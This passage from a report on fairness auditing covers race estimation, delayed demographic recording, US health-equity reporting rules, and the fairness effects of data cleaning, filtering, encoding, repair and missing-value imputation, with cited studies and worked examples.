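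A small sample can also make name-based estimates more useful. Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, combine BISG probabilities for everyone with the true race of a subset. They calculate the disparity in two ways, once with the weighted method and once as the slope of a regression of the outcome on the probability *p*. In a large sample with correct probabilities,

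weighted estimate = true disparity − E[Cov(*Y*, S | *p*)] / Var(S)

regression estimate = true disparity + E[Cov(*Y*, *p* | S)] / Var(*p*)

If the two covariances have the same sign, the true disparity lies between the estimates. The auditor can check the signs on the subset. On voter registration and COMPAS data, the resulting ranges were up to 5.5 times narrower than those from earlier methods.

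Some organisations already collect such subsets. Elzayn and colleagues describe how Meta, after a settlement over housing adverts, worked with the polling firm YouGov to ask users for their race. Researchers studying US tax audits instead matched some taxpayers to voter registration records that include race.

### Changing how the clinic asks

The most durable remedy is to record group membership at the first visit, since incomplete registration seems to explain part of the delay. Gosciak and colleagues also found that patients identified promptly were more likely to attend practices with software for billing and administration. This is only an association, and the researchers call for testing changes that might reduce delay. They also suggest adding data from insurers, which may have stricter reporting standards.

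A good form would separate "not yet asked", "declined" and "unknown", since each needs to be handled differently. It would also let people choose more than one category. A clinic that changes its form should record the date, because weights learned from earlier patients may no longer apply.

### Exploiting delay to pass an audit

Delay can also work in an organisation's favour, as Gosciak and colleagues warn. They report no actual case, but exploiting it would be easy.

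Suppose an insurer pays a clinic a bonus if the gap in diabetes testing between its White and Black patients is below 5 points. The clinic has tested 700 of 1,000 White patients and 600 of 1,000 Black patients, a gap of 10 points. If staff wait until after the deadline to enter race for 150 untested Black patients, the measured rate for Black patients rises to 600/850, or 71%, and the measured gap disappears, though nobody has tested another patient or entered anything false. By the next year the records are complete, so a static copy made then shows no sign of the delay.

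The insurer could detect this at the deadline without knowing anyone's race, because it knows who had a test. Race is missing for 150 of the 700 untested patients and for none of the 1,300 tested ones. This pattern would be unusual, since the patients identified late in Gosciak and colleagues' data were *more* likely to have had a test. It would not prove intent, because a clinic may see its untested patients less often. The better safeguard is for the insurer to hold back part of the bonus until it has recalculated the gap with complete data, which removes the benefit of delay whatever its cause.

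### Whether to collect race at all

Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that collecting more data about people's race, gender or sexuality can harm the people it is supposed to protect. One concern is privacy, since anyone who obtains the data can use them to discriminate. Another is that an organisation may collect data for an audit and later use them for something people never agreed to, or expand its surveillance of a group in the name of fairness.

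They also object to fixed categories. A single box for race reduces a complex and sometimes changing identity, along with a history of oppression, to a personal attribute. Whoever designs the categories also influences what counts as unfair treatment. Estimating race makes some of these problems worse, because people may not know that an organisation has classified them and can't correct a mistake. Andrus and Villeneuve warn of a backlash like the one Facebook faced after inferring users' "ethnic affinity".

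The main reply is that discrimination is hard to see without data on group membership, as Andrus and Villeneuve themselves acknowledge. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many US states and localities left race out of their records, which largely hid the greater vulnerability of Black, Indigenous and Latino communities until the data improved. Gosciak and colleagues add that using race to measure disparities does not mean doctors should use it to decide treatment.

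The objections are strongest against storing a guessed race in each person's file, where other departments can find it. They are weaker when an organisation asks people directly, explains the purpose, lets them decline, and gives only the audit team access. Andrus and Villeneuve want organisations to deal with the risks before collecting such data and to give the affected communities a say in how the data are used, but they do not oppose all collection.

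### US rules on health results by race in December 2026

Federal policy has moved away from rewarding health equity since 2025, but one important duty to report by race remains for Medicaid and CHIP, the insurance programme for children in families with modest incomes. In a 2025 letter to state officials, *2027 Updates to the Child and Adult Core Health Care Quality Measurement*, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) requires states to break down half of the mandatory quality measures for 2027 by race and ethnicity, sex and geography. States must report the results by 31 December 2027. For both 2026 and 2027, CMS lists 12 child measures and 5 adult behavioural health measures for this breakdown.

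CMS can withhold federal Medicaid money from states that don't comply, but states may request a one-year exemption for a population they can't report on, according to KFF's *Trump Administration Drops Medicaid Vaccine Reporting Requirements*. These reporting requirements could change in later years. *37 states partner with CMS on initiative to rethink Medicaid quality measures* (Minemyer, 2026) reports that CMS began the partnership in September.

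Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, has dropped some related incentives. Healthcare Dive reports that from 2026 hospitals no longer have to report a health equity metric or certain screenings for social needs. Becker's Payer Issues reports in *CMS finalizes 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D rule* that Medicare also cancelled a planned reward for private Medicare insurers. The reward, formerly called the Health Equity Index, concerned members with specified social risk factors.

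The federal categories for race and ethnicity are also changing. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) revised them in 2024, adding a Middle Eastern or North African category. The revision remains in effect, but OMB (2026) has postponed the deadline for agencies' action plans to 28 March 2027. Ogletree Deakins, a law firm, gives 28 September 2029 as the deadline for updating federal data collections. The Census Bureau has dropped its plan to use the new categories in its 2027 American Community Survey, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection*. For several years, an auditor may therefore have to combine records that use different categories, and a group's rate could change because the definition of the group changed.

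Some states go further. As of 2025, according to Gosciak and colleagues, Michigan's Medicaid payments for reducing disparities covered five measures, including diabetes testing and postpartum care. California required hospitals to submit a yearly equity report and action plan, starting in mid-2025. The researchers found no widespread requirement for healthcare organisations to record race promptly, so a provider could meet a reporting deadline with much of its race data still missing.

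## Auditing how the data are cleaned, filtered and encoded

Once records arrive, a team deletes some, corrects suspicious values and encodes the remaining records as numbers. These steps are easier to test than collection or reporting because the team usually still has the raw file and the code.

### Testing one step at a time

A test of one step works as follows:

1. Split the raw records at random into a training set and a test set.
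2. Train the model with the pipeline as it stands, and measure the disparity on the test set.
3. Take out the step in question, retrain, and measure the disparity on the same test set. Keep everything else the same, including the random seed, the order of the other steps and the way the team tunes the model.
4. Subtract the second disparity from the first.
5. Repeat with new random splits, and compare the average difference with how much it varies from split to split.

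A step that deletes incomplete rows should do so only in the training set, since the test set has to include people with incomplete applications. Both versions of the pipeline then need the same rule for handling blanks in the test set. A step that calculates something from the data, such as an average income, should use only the training set, or information about the test set leaks into the model. Some steps can't be removed without a replacement, since most models need numbers instead of words such as "nurse", so the auditor substitutes a standard alternative.

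Suppose the bank tests its rule of dropping incomplete applications. These invented results show the true positive rate difference between groups A and B, in percentage points:

| Split | With the rule | Without it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 18 | +9 |
| 2 | 21 | 25 | −4 |
| 3 | 31 | 25 | +6 |
| 4 | 18 | 23 | −5 |
| 5 | 28 | 24 | +4 |
| Average | 25 | 23 | +2 |

On average, the gap is 2 points larger with the rule. But the change has a standard deviation of 6.2 points across splits, so its standard error is 6.2/√5 = 2.8 and its 95% confidence interval runs from −5.7 to 9.7 points, which puts the apparent effect well within the variation. An auditor who ran only the first split would have attributed a third of the gap to the rule, and one who ran only the fourth would have concluded that the rule helps group B.

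This doesn't satisfy the rule, because a true effect of 9 points would also fit the results. More splits would make the interval too narrow, because different splits of one file share most of their records. They also can't make up for having few people from group B in the file.

An auditor who tests many steps will also find some false alarms. Out of 20 harmless steps, one on average will look significant at the usual 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides that level by the number of tests, so each of the 20 steps would need a p-value of 0.25% or lower to count as significant.

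### Which steps did harm in 37 pipelines

In 2019, *The Impact of Data Preparation on the Fairness of Software Systems* reported that randomly discarding records to balance the outcomes can have undesired effects on fairness, and *FairPrep* offered a framework for evaluating cleaning steps. In the first large study, *Fair Preprocessing* (2021), Biswas and Rajan tested 69 steps in 37 pipelines, most of them from Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. The pipelines used five datasets: German Credit, Adult, Bank, COMPAS and a list of passengers on the Titanic.

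They ran each pipeline with and without a step, ten times, and looked at whose predictions changed. Let *G* be the number of people in a group who get a favourable prediction only with the step, *L* the number who get one only without it, and *n* the size of the group. For selection rates, the effect of the step is

(*G* − *L*)/*n* for the disadvantaged group − (*G* − *L*)/*n* for the advantaged group

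A positive value means that the step favours the disadvantaged group. On a single test set, the value equals the change in the selection rate difference, so this is the same test as the bank's. They defined similar measures for true positive rates and other error rates.

In one German Credit pipeline, a step that selects the most useful input columns took a favourable prediction away from 1.1% of women and 3.6% of men. If nobody gained one, the step changed the gap in selection rates (the share of each group given a favourable prediction) by 3.6 − 1.1 = 2.5 points in favour of women. Without this step and the one alongside it, the selection rate was 11.7 points higher for men, and with both it was 0.5 points higher for women. A biased step can therefore offset a bias from elsewhere, and removing it may make the model's decisions less equal.

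Biswas and Rajan concluded that filtering records and removing rows with missing values introduce bias, because both change the make-up of the data. In the Titanic data, where a fifth of the rows lack a value, two pipelines that deleted those rows became less fair, while two that filled in the missing values did better. However, when the researchers tried standard steps on four of the datasets, resampling had the largest effects. It balances favourable and unfavourable outcomes by deleting records or generating new ones, and it increased bias in three of the four datasets. Rescaling numbers usually made little difference.

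Filtering was not always harmful either. ProPublica's COMPAS pipeline drops defendants whose screening and arrest were more than 30 days apart. This removes a larger share of men than of women, but the measured effect on fairness was below half a percentage point. However, Biswas and Rajan measured fairness on COMPAS by race, and a comparison of men with women might have come out differently.

The seventeen steps that improved the model's performance had moderate to high bias. Most of the steps that made performance worse were also biased, so a team could drop those without hurting performance. But a list of good and bad steps would be unreliable, because the same rescaling step had opposite effects in two German Credit pipelines with different models. Results also varied a lot between runs for the German Credit and Titanic datasets, which have about 1,000 rows each.

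### When cleaning runs automatically

Companies that retrain a model every night can't check each record by hand, so they rely on automatic cleaning. Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Data Cleaning can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-Based Decision Making*, trained 26,400 models to see what this does to fairness. They used Adult, its replacement based on newer census data, German Credit, a larger credit dataset and a heart disease dataset, and examined three kinds of error:

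- *Missing values*: they filled in blanks with an average, the most common value or a marker for "missing".
- *Outliers*: they replaced unusually high or low numbers with a typical value.
- *Label errors*: they used a program to find labels that were probably wrong, and reversed them.

For each combination of dataset, model and cleaning method, they made 20 random splits and trained five models per split. They compared the 100 results with those from uncleaned data, using a significance test with a Bonferroni correction. The table gives the share of combinations in which cleaning had a significant effect. Precision is the share of selected people who really qualify.

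| | Missing values | Outliers | Label errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate gap worse | 37% | 49% | 5% |
| True positive rate gap better | 15% | 4% | 81% |
| Precision gap worse | 22% | 24% | 48% |
| Precision gap better | 31% | 15% | 33% |
| Accuracy worse | 13% | 48% | 24% |
| Accuracy better | 44% | 22% | 62% |

There is little reason to clean outliers here. One common rule flags any value that lies outside the middle half of the data by more than 1.5 times the width of that half. If the middle half of incomes lies between 2,000 and 4,000, the rule flags every income above 7,000, and the program may replace a correct income of 7,500 with the average. This rule worsened fairness in 50% of cases, compared with 25% for a rule that flags values more than three standard deviations from the mean.

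Guha and colleagues' figures for missing values seem to conflict with Biswas and Rajan's. Guha and colleagues deleted incomplete rows from their "uncleaned" training data, because most models can't use them, so they were comparing filling in blanks with deleting rows. Filling in blanks widened the true positive rate gap more than twice as often as it narrowed it. Biswas and Rajan's evidence for the opposite comes mainly from a few pipelines on one small dataset. Neither filling in blanks nor deleting rows is safe by default, and the method of filling in blanks also matters, as the next section explains.

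The good result for label errors comes from only 21 combinations. Nobody had verified the labels in the test sets, so the models may have become better at predicting biased labels. Some of the significant effects may also be noise, because five models trained on the same split are not independent tests.

The choice of which groups to compare can reverse the conclusion. When Guha and colleagues compared people with two advantages to people with two disadvantages, such as white men and Black women, filling in missing values improved the precision gap in 52% of combinations and worsened it in 6%.

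In 37 of 40 cases (each a combination of a dataset with one protected attribute, an error type and a fairness measure), at least one cleaning method did not make fairness worse, and in 23 at least one improved it. A team can therefore try several methods, but it should choose between them on validation data and use the test set only for the chosen method, because the best result may be partly due to luck. According to *Data Quality Awareness* (2024), a survey of the field, researchers still don't know whether existing cleaning methods can be adapted to fairness or whether new ones are needed.

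### Filters for "complete" health records

Medical researchers often keep only patients whose records look complete. In *Biases in Race and Ethnicity Introduced by Filtering Electronic Health Records*, Acitores Cortina, Fatapour and colleagues (2025) applied 19 such filters, one at a time, to four databases with nearly 12 million patients. Nine checked basic facts, such as whether the patient was alive, had an address on file or had a diagnosis within some age range. Three required at least one diagnosis, prescription or outpatient visit. The other seven required a minimum period of observation, from one week to six years.

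Some filters removed most of the patients. At Cedars-Sinai, a hospital group in Los Angeles, 33% of patients had a recorded prescription and 18% had six years of observation. The losses differed by race:

- At Cedars-Sinai, Black patients lost significantly more than white patients under 16 of the 19 filters.
- At Columbia University's medical centre in New York, American Indian and Alaska Native patients lost the most of any known racial group under 18 filters, and Black patients came second under 16.
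- In UK Biobank, which is 94% white, every other group lost more than the overall average, especially Black participants.
- In All of Us, a US research programme that recruits under-represented groups, most groups followed a similar pattern, though many still lost significantly more than white participants.

After filtering, White patients therefore usually made up a larger share of patients whose race was known. At both hospitals, the group of patients of unknown race shrank the most, so the filtered data also look better documented than the original data.

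Even a small change can be statistically significant here. The test combines a group with white patients and compares the group's share of that total before and after the filter. At Cedars-Sinai, Black patients' share was 15.8% before filtering. If a million Black and white patients remained, a fall to 15.6% would be highly significant but would affect few models. An auditor should therefore calculate each group's retention rate, as in the attrition table. Acitores Cortina and colleagues likewise recommend that researchers publish the size of each group before and after filtering.

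A thin record can belong to someone who is healthy or to someone who can't get to a doctor. The filter removes both, and the second kind is more common in groups with poor access to care. The age filters work differently, because their effects partly reflect age differences between the groups. The study did not train any models, so it shows which patients are removed but not how their removal affects predictions. The single-step test could measure that effect, provided the test set includes the patients the filter would remove.

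### Faults in encoding

Encoding turns what people wrote into a form that a program can store and a model can use. Researchers have rarely studied its effect on fairness. Black and colleagues mention accented names and unstable addresses in their Pipeline Cards without measuring their effects, but the mechanisms are simple enough to check.

**Names with accents.** A bank may store the name "García" in a text format called UTF-8. If the loading program expects ASCII, an older format with no accented letters, it can't read the "í". Some programs then skip the row. Others delete the letter, and "Garca" may no longer match the applicant's record at the credit bureau. The auditor can load a small file of invented names and count how many come out intact. The single-step test will miss the fault if the auditor splits the records after loading them, because the skipped applicants won't be in the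 test set either.

**Merging small groups into "other" can hide disparities.** Suppose a bank approves 40% of its white applicants, 60% of 100 applicants from group C and 20% of 100 from group D. If the file lists C and D as "other", the approval rate for "other" is 40% and the audit finds no disparity. Teams merge small groups because their rates are uncertain, but with 100 people the margin of error is only 8 to 10 points, far less than the 40-point difference between C and D. Acitores Cortina and colleagues combined UK Biobank's Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi and Chinese participants into "Asian" to match US categories, so their results can't show whether a filter affected these groups differently. An auditor should keep the original column even if the model uses a merged one.

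Encoding categories as numbers can make a model treat them as quantities. If a program numbers occupations alphabetically, with cleaner as 0, lawyer as 1 and nurse as 2, a linear model has to place lawyers exactly halfway between cleaners and nurses. One-hot encoding avoids this by giving each occupation its own column of zeros and ones. Biswas and Rajan found that numbering categories introduced bias in the German Credit and Titanic data. They measured that bias relative to one-hot encoding, so the result shows that the two encodings differ, but not that one-hot encoding is neutral.

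A clinic might predict missed appointments from how far away each patient lives. A patient who has moved three times since registering may live 2 km away while the address on file is 30 km away. For patients with stable homes, the distance column measures travel, but for others it partly measures how long ago their address was updated. The auditor can phone a sample of patients in each group to check their addresses, then recompute the distances.

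### Repairing the data before training

Some methods change the finished training data, rather than the cleaning steps, to remove discrimination. Recent ones often rely on causal reasoning. The analyst chooses the admissible attributes, which are the columns through which group membership may legitimately affect the outcome. The method then alters the records so that group membership affects the outcome only through those columns.

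Zheng, Jiang and Tan (2025), in *CausalPre*, use the example of hiring for manual labour, where strength is admissible and sex should not matter. With invented numbers for 100 men and 100 women:

| | Number | Hired in the data | Hired after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong men | 60 | 54 | 42 |
| Other men | 40 | 16 | 8 |
| Strong women | 40 | 16 | 28 |
| Other women | 60 | 4 | 12 |

Overall, the company hired 70% of strong applicants and 20% of the rest. The repair gives men and women those same rates, which reduces the gap in hiring from 50 points to 10. The remaining 10 points reflect the difference in recorded strength. In symbols, if *A* is the admissible attribute, the repaired data follow

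P(S, *A*, *Y*) = P(S, *A*) × P(*Y* | *A*)

Real datasets have many columns, and older methods either needed a full map of which column causes which or distorted the relationships between columns. CausalPre estimates the fair distribution without such a map, using small, overlapping sets of columns, and then adjusts the records to match. In tests on benchmark datasets, it achieved causal fairness while keeping predictions useful.

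The method still assumes that the analyst has sorted the columns correctly and that the earlier stages worked. Suppose the men and women are equally strong, but a foreman underrated the women. The remaining 10-point gap is then entirely measurement error, but the repair treats it as legitimate and preserves it. The method also can't restore applicants whom a filter deleted, or detect a zero that means "not reported".

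Sorting columns into admissible and inadmissible may be difficult. *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (Zheng, Jiang and Tan, 2026) gives the example of a postcode in a loan application. The postcode can stand in for race, but it can also reveal that the town's only large factory is about to close, and treating it as inadmissible discards that useful warning. The paper's method, LatentPre, adds a hidden variable for local economic conditions, estimates it from the postcode and the outcomes, and blocks the postcode's other influence.

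The hidden variable has to be independent of race, which is doubtful in the paper's example. If Black applicants more often live in towns with failing factories, local conditions and race are related, and LatentPre can keep at most the part of the warning that is unrelated to race. An auditor can't check the estimate directly because nobody recorded the variable.

Another approach is to change the data less. *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (Sohn, Lin and Song, 2026) shows that a model's predictions can't depend on group membership more strongly than its input data do. Removing every trace of the group from the data is therefore stricter than necessary and can reduce accuracy. Sohn, Lin and Song instead alter the data just enough to weaken the link between the group and the predictions, and give conditions under which other models trained on the same data will also become fairer. This suits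 an organisation that shares data without knowing which models the recipients will train.

All these repairs are hard to evaluate. In the hiring example, a model trained on the repaired data might recommend 28 strong women. The company hired only 16, so a test against its past decisions would count at least 12 of the recommendations as mistakes. Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025) argue in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* that fairness and accuracy measured on biased data are themselves biased, and that the apparent conflict between them may disappear on data from a "fair world". But if the repair also produces the test data, a good score mostly shows that the model learned what the repair put in. A better test would use an outcome that the past decisions did not determine, such as a strength test given to every applicant.

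## Auditing how missing values are filled in

Most models can't process missing values, so a team has to delete incomplete rows, fill the blanks with estimates or choose a model that accepts missing values. Teams often make this choice without much thought. *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* (Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) cites a review of clinical machine learning papers in which 65% mentioned missing data, but fewer than 10% stated their assumptions about it and only 24% checked how their handling of it affected the results.

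### The main choices and what they assume

| Method | What it does | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Complete-case analysis | Deletes every row with a blank | The deleted people resemble the rest (MCAR) |
| Mean or mode imputation | Fills a blank with the column's average or most common value | Values are missing by chance, and one figure suits everybody |
| Group mean imputation | Uses the average of the person's own group | Values are missing by chance within each group |
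| Nearest-neighbour imputation | Uses the average of the most similar people | People who are alike on the recorded columns are alike on the missing one (MAR) |
| Multiple imputation | Draws several plausible values for each blank | The recorded columns explain which values are missing (MAR) |
| Missingness indicator | Adds a column that marks the blanks | A blank means the same thing in training and in use |
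| Model that accepts gaps | Treats "missing" as a value in its own right | The same as for an indicator |

The usual form of multiple imputation is chained equations (MICE). It starts by filling every blank with a rough value, such as the column's median. It then predicts each incomplete column in turn from the other columns and replaces the rough values with random draws from the predicted distribution. After several rounds, this gives one completed dataset. The team repeats the process to get, say, ten datasets, trains a model on each and averages the ten predictions. If the ten predictions for a person differ, the missing values affect that person's result.

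Deletion is far more common in practice than multiple imputation. Bhatti and colleagues cite a 2012 review in which 81% of studies deleted incomplete rows and 8% used multiple imputation.

Some missing values need no estimate. *Adapting Fairness Interventions to Missing Values* (Feng, Calmon and Wang, 2023) gives the example of a health survey that asks how quickly people got care for an illness. People who weren't ill skip the question, so there is no true value to estimate for them.

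### A worked example

Suppose a bank has 100 applicants from each of two groups. The average income is 50,000 in group A and 30,000 in group B. Income is missing for 10% of group A and 40% of group B, by chance within each group. The bank approves anyone with an income over 40,000, which is 80% of group A and 20% of group B.

The average of the recorded incomes is (90 × 50 + 60 × 30)/150 = 42. If the bank fills every blank with 42, group A's average becomes 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 42 = 49.2 and group B's becomes 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 42 = 34.8. The income gap shrinks from 20 to 14.4. The effect on approvals is much larger:

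| | Income gap | Group A approved | Group B approved | Approval gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True incomes | 20 | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| Blanks filled with 42 | 14.4 | 82% | 52% | 30 points |
| Blanks filled with the group's average | 20 | 82% | 12% | 70 points |
| Blanks filled with random draws from the group's incomes | 20 | 80% | 20% | 60 points |

If the blanks are filled with 42, all 40 people in group B with a blank pass the cut-off, though only 8 of them earn enough. An audit of selection rates would find half the true disparity. The extra approvals may not help group B, since 32 people get loans they can't afford under the bank's own rule. If the cut-off were for a benefit that only people earning under 40 could claim, the same 32 people would wrongly lose it.

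Filling in group averages gives the right income gap but the wrong approvals. It removes the variation within each group, so no group B applicant with a missing value is approved. Random draws give the right approval rate for the group on average, but often approve the wrong individuals. Deleting the incomplete rows would also give the right rates here, because the values are missing by chance within each group, but 50 applicants would still need a decision.

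Jeong, Wang and Calmon (2021), in *Fairness without Imputation*, show where such differences come from. Suppose the team fills every blank with the one number that has the lowest average squared error. If values are missing by chance within each group, the difference between the groups' errors is

|(*p*₁ − *p*₀)(*m*₁ − *m*₀)² + (*V*₀ − *V*₁)|

where *p* is a group's share of all the missing values, *m* is its average and *V* is its variance. In the example, group B has 80% of the missing values, so if the variances are equal, the difference is 0.6 × 20² = 240. The best single number is 34, the true average of the missing incomes, which is 16 away from group A's average and 4 away from group B's (16² − 4² = 240). The recorded average of 42 is 8 away from A's and 12 away from B's, a difference of only 80 and in the other direction. Reducing the overall error can therefore widen the gap in data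 quality and change which group has the worse data.

### Why the data can't identify the best method

Jeanselme and colleagues prove that filling in missing values with a group's own average instead of everyone's average can make the estimates worse for the group it is meant to help, even though it seems fairer.

People in group B may tend to leave the income box blank when their income is high. Those who leave it blank might then earn 38 on average, in which case the group's recorded average of 30 is too low by 8, while the overall average of 42 is too high by only 4. The group's average is the better fill only if the missing incomes average less than 36, the midpoint between 30 and 42. The bank can't tell from the recorded data which method is better, because those data are the same whether the missing incomes average more or less than 36.

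Jeanselme and colleagues describe three ways in which medical records come to have more blanks for some groups:

- *Limited access to care*: a group has fewer tests because its members live far from a hospital or lack insurance. Within the group, the tests may be missing by chance.
- *Guidelines based on other patients*: doctors order a heart scan when a patient reports chest pain, but women with heart failure more often report fatigue. The missingness depends on a recorded symptom (MAR).
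- *A doctor's expectations*: doctors weigh only patients who look underweight or overweight. The missingness depends on the weight itself (MNAR).

They simulated each mechanism 100 times, with 100,000 people in the majority group and 1,000 in the minority. A different method gave the smallest gap in predictive performance between the groups for each mechanism: group averages under limited access, ordinary MICE under the guidelines, and MICE with group membership and missingness indicators under the doctors' expectations. Overall performance was similar for every method because the minority was only 1% of the population. But under limited access, the choice between the overall average and group averages changed the minority's AUC by more than 0.1.

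The researchers then used MIMIC-III, a set of intensive care records, to predict which of 36,296 patients would die within a week. The inputs were the results of 67 laboratory tests, many of which were missing because doctors had not ordered the tests. Filling in missing results with the overall average gave an AUC of 0.745, and using separate averages for Black patients and others gave 0.744, so the two methods are interchangeable by this usual standard.

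The two methods had opposite effects on fairness. The researchers assumed that a hospital would give priority care to the 30% of patients with the highest predicted risk, and counted how often the model missed patients who died. With the overall average, it missed Black patients less often than other patients. With separate averages, it missed them more often, and by a wider margin. The test set had only about 3,600 patients, so the exact size of either gap is uncertain, but a team that compared the methods only on AUC would not have seen either gap.

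No imputation method was best for every group. MICE with group membership and missingness indicators had the smallest AUC gap between Black patients and others but the largest gap between patients with public and private insurance.

### The error from using complete rows only

Deleting incomplete rows affects the audit as well as the model, because the auditor then measures fairness only on the people who remain. *Assessing Fairness in the Presence of Missing Data* (Zhang and Long, 2021) shows how wrong that measurement can be. The paper measures fairness as the difference between two groups' average prediction errors, and it allows the auditor to weight the complete rows by inverse probability, as for late group membership.

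With high probability, the error in the estimated disparity is at most the sum of two terms. The first measures how much the weighted complete rows differ from the full population in each group. The second reflects chance and shrinks as the number of complete rows grows, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the smaller group's size. More data does not reduce the first term, so a large file with the wrong weights gives a precise but wrong answer. Goel and colleagues reached the same conclusion about files that are missing some people entirely.

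The bound is loose. In a simulation with 50,000 people in each group, the actual accuracy gap was about 13 percentage points, but the bound showed only that it was probably between 0 and 25. The bound therefore couldn't rule out that the model was equally accurate for both groups, even though this was an easy case in which missingness depended only on group membership.

Zhang and Long also hid values of one input and the outcome in the COMPAS data and compared the estimated accuracy gap between men and women with the true one. These are the average errors in percentage points:

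| Weights | MCAR | MAR | MNAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 1.5 | 5.3 |
| Correct | 1.1 | 1.1 | 3.8 |
| Estimated by logistic regression | 1.2 | 1.2 | 5.1 |
| Estimated by a support vector machine | 1.4 | 46.5 | 9.6 |

Under MAR, a suitable model for the weights removes most of the avoidable error, but an unsuitable one can produce very large errors. Under MNAR, the estimated weights barely help, and an auditor couldn't obtain the correct weights because they depend on the missing values.

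A team won't notice these errors while training the model. *Analysis of Missingness Scenarios for Observational Health Data* compared three ways of estimating how accurate a model would be in use. The model's average accuracy was 77%. The estimates were off by up to about 10 percentage points, except in one scenario where deleting incomplete rows led to an error of up to 25 points.

### The case against filling in blanks before training

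The usual procedure is to fill in the blanks first and then train a model, perhaps with an algorithm that limits disparities. Jeong and colleagues argue that these two steps shouldn't be separate. One reason is that a fairness algorithm treats the filled-in values as real data, including the unequal error described above. The researchers also prove that no method of filling in blanks is fair for every kind of model, because for some data, every method that permits a fair and accurate model of one type rules out a fair and accurate model of another. The proof doesn't show how common such data are. The best pairing of method and algorithm varied in their experiments. One fairness algorithm worked much better with averages than with nearest neighbours on COMPAS, but slightly better with nearest neighbours on Adult.

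Feng and colleagues add that a blank can be useful information, which is lost when the blank is filled in. Suppose a clinic asks 100 patients whether they drink "never" or "sometimes". Forty answer "never", 40 answer "sometimes", and all 80 are healthy. The other 20 leave the question blank because they have a drinking problem. If the clinic changes those blanks to "never", 60 people have the same answer in the data and 40 of them are healthy, so the model's best prediction for all 60 is "healthy". The same happens if the clinic changes the blanks to "sometimes". The model is then right 80% of the time, whereas a model trained on data with the blanks kept could be right every time. Feng and colleagues prove that this kind of loss can also occur under a fairness constraint, and that neither more data nor a better imputation method can prevent it.

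The simplest remedy is a missingness indicator. In a linear model, the team sets each blank to zero and adds a column that is 1 when the value is missing. If the model adds 2 points for each thousand of income and 70 points for a blank, it treats a blank like an income of 35 thousand. Fitting the model in effect sets this fill value to predict the outcome well, rather than to match the missing incomes.

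Feng and colleagues also propose more flexible methods that work with existing fairness algorithms. One lets the weight on a column change when another column is blank, so occupation can count for more when income is missing. Another divides people into clusters according to which columns are blank and trains a separate model for each cluster, provided each cluster has enough people from every group. For non-linear models, FairMissBag adds indicators for missing values, trains many fair models on random resamples of the data, and combines their predictions.

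In tests on Adult and COMPAS with values deliberately hidden, the new linear methods did about as well as filling in the blanks when values were missing by chance or for reasons recorded in the data. When missingness depended on the hidden values themselves, indicators and flexible weights did clearly better, especially on accuracy. The clustering method usually found only one cluster in these datasets. The methods were also tested on a survey of US high school students with real blanks, where 35.5% of White and Asian students had no answer about their second carer's education, compared with 51.0% of under-represented minority students. With one fairness algorithm, all three methods beat filling in the blanks. With another, indicators helped only slightly, and flexible weights raised accuracy but reduced fairness.

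Jeong and colleagues instead use decision trees that accept missing values. At each split, such as "income over 40?", the tree also learns whether to send people with a missing value to the "yes" or the "no" side. Training minimises a combination of prediction errors and a fairness penalty. On COMPAS, their trees were more accurate than three existing fairness algorithms at the same gap in false negative rates between groups. On Adult, the trees tied with the best of the three algorithms, which reached a smaller gap than the trees on the high school survey.

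Using blanks as information also has drawbacks. Feng and colleagues point out that applicants may learn to hide an unfavourable value if leaving it blank gives them a better result. Indicators can also harm a group whose values are missing for an irrelevant reason. In Jeanselme and colleagues' limited-access simulation, adding indicators lowered predictive performance for the minority.

### When missingness changes between training and use

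A method that is fair in testing may become unfair if blanks become more or less common, start to mean something different, or are filled in differently. Suppose the bank filled blanks with 42 when training its model but didn't tell its branches. A branch that serves mostly group B calculates its own average, 31, and uses that. Everyone there with a blank now falls below the cut-off instead of above it. Jeong and colleagues prove that such a mismatch can create a disparity even if the model had none in training. The possible increase depends on how many values are missing in each group and how different the two fills are. The bank should therefore distribute the fill value or the fitted imputation method with the model.

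Which values are missing can also change. If the bank makes the income box compulsory, applicants who would have left it blank may enter a rough guess, and a model that relied on the indicator loses that information. Jeanselme and colleagues recommend that teams report how they expect missingness to change once the model is in use.

*When Does Task-Aware Imputation Matter?* (2026) has a test design that an auditor could borrow. In some runs, it hides 10% or 30% of the values in the training data and a different share, between 10% and 70%, in the test data. In others, it keeps the share the same but changes the missingness mechanism between training and test data, for example from missing completely at random (MCAR) to missing not at random (MNAR). An auditor can run the same combinations and see how much the disparity changes across them.

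### Whether to delete or fill in

Researchers appear to disagree about whether deleting rows or filling in blanks is fairer. Martínez-Plumed, Ferri and colleagues (2019) made an early case against deletion in *Fairness and Missing Values*. They compared rows with blanks to complete rows in the Adult, COMPAS and Titanic datasets, using two protected attributes for each, and found smaller disparities among the rows with blanks in all six comparisons. In COMPAS, for instance, the share of people who did not reoffend was 2 points higher for women than for men among rows with blanks, and 12 points higher among complete rows. They concluded that deleting the incomplete rows removes the fairer part of the data.

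Bhatti and colleagues later recommended the opposite, using German Credit, Adult and COMPAS. Deletion gave the fairest models on average, and filling in the most common value or using nearest neighbours gave the least fair. The handling of blanks had a significant effect in 13 of 18 combinations of dataset, protected attribute and fairness measure, while the mechanism that produced the blanks had a significant effect in only four. They also report that a 2021 follow-up by Martínez-Plumed's team, with six datasets, found that filling in blanks gave higher accuracy but lower fairness than deletion.

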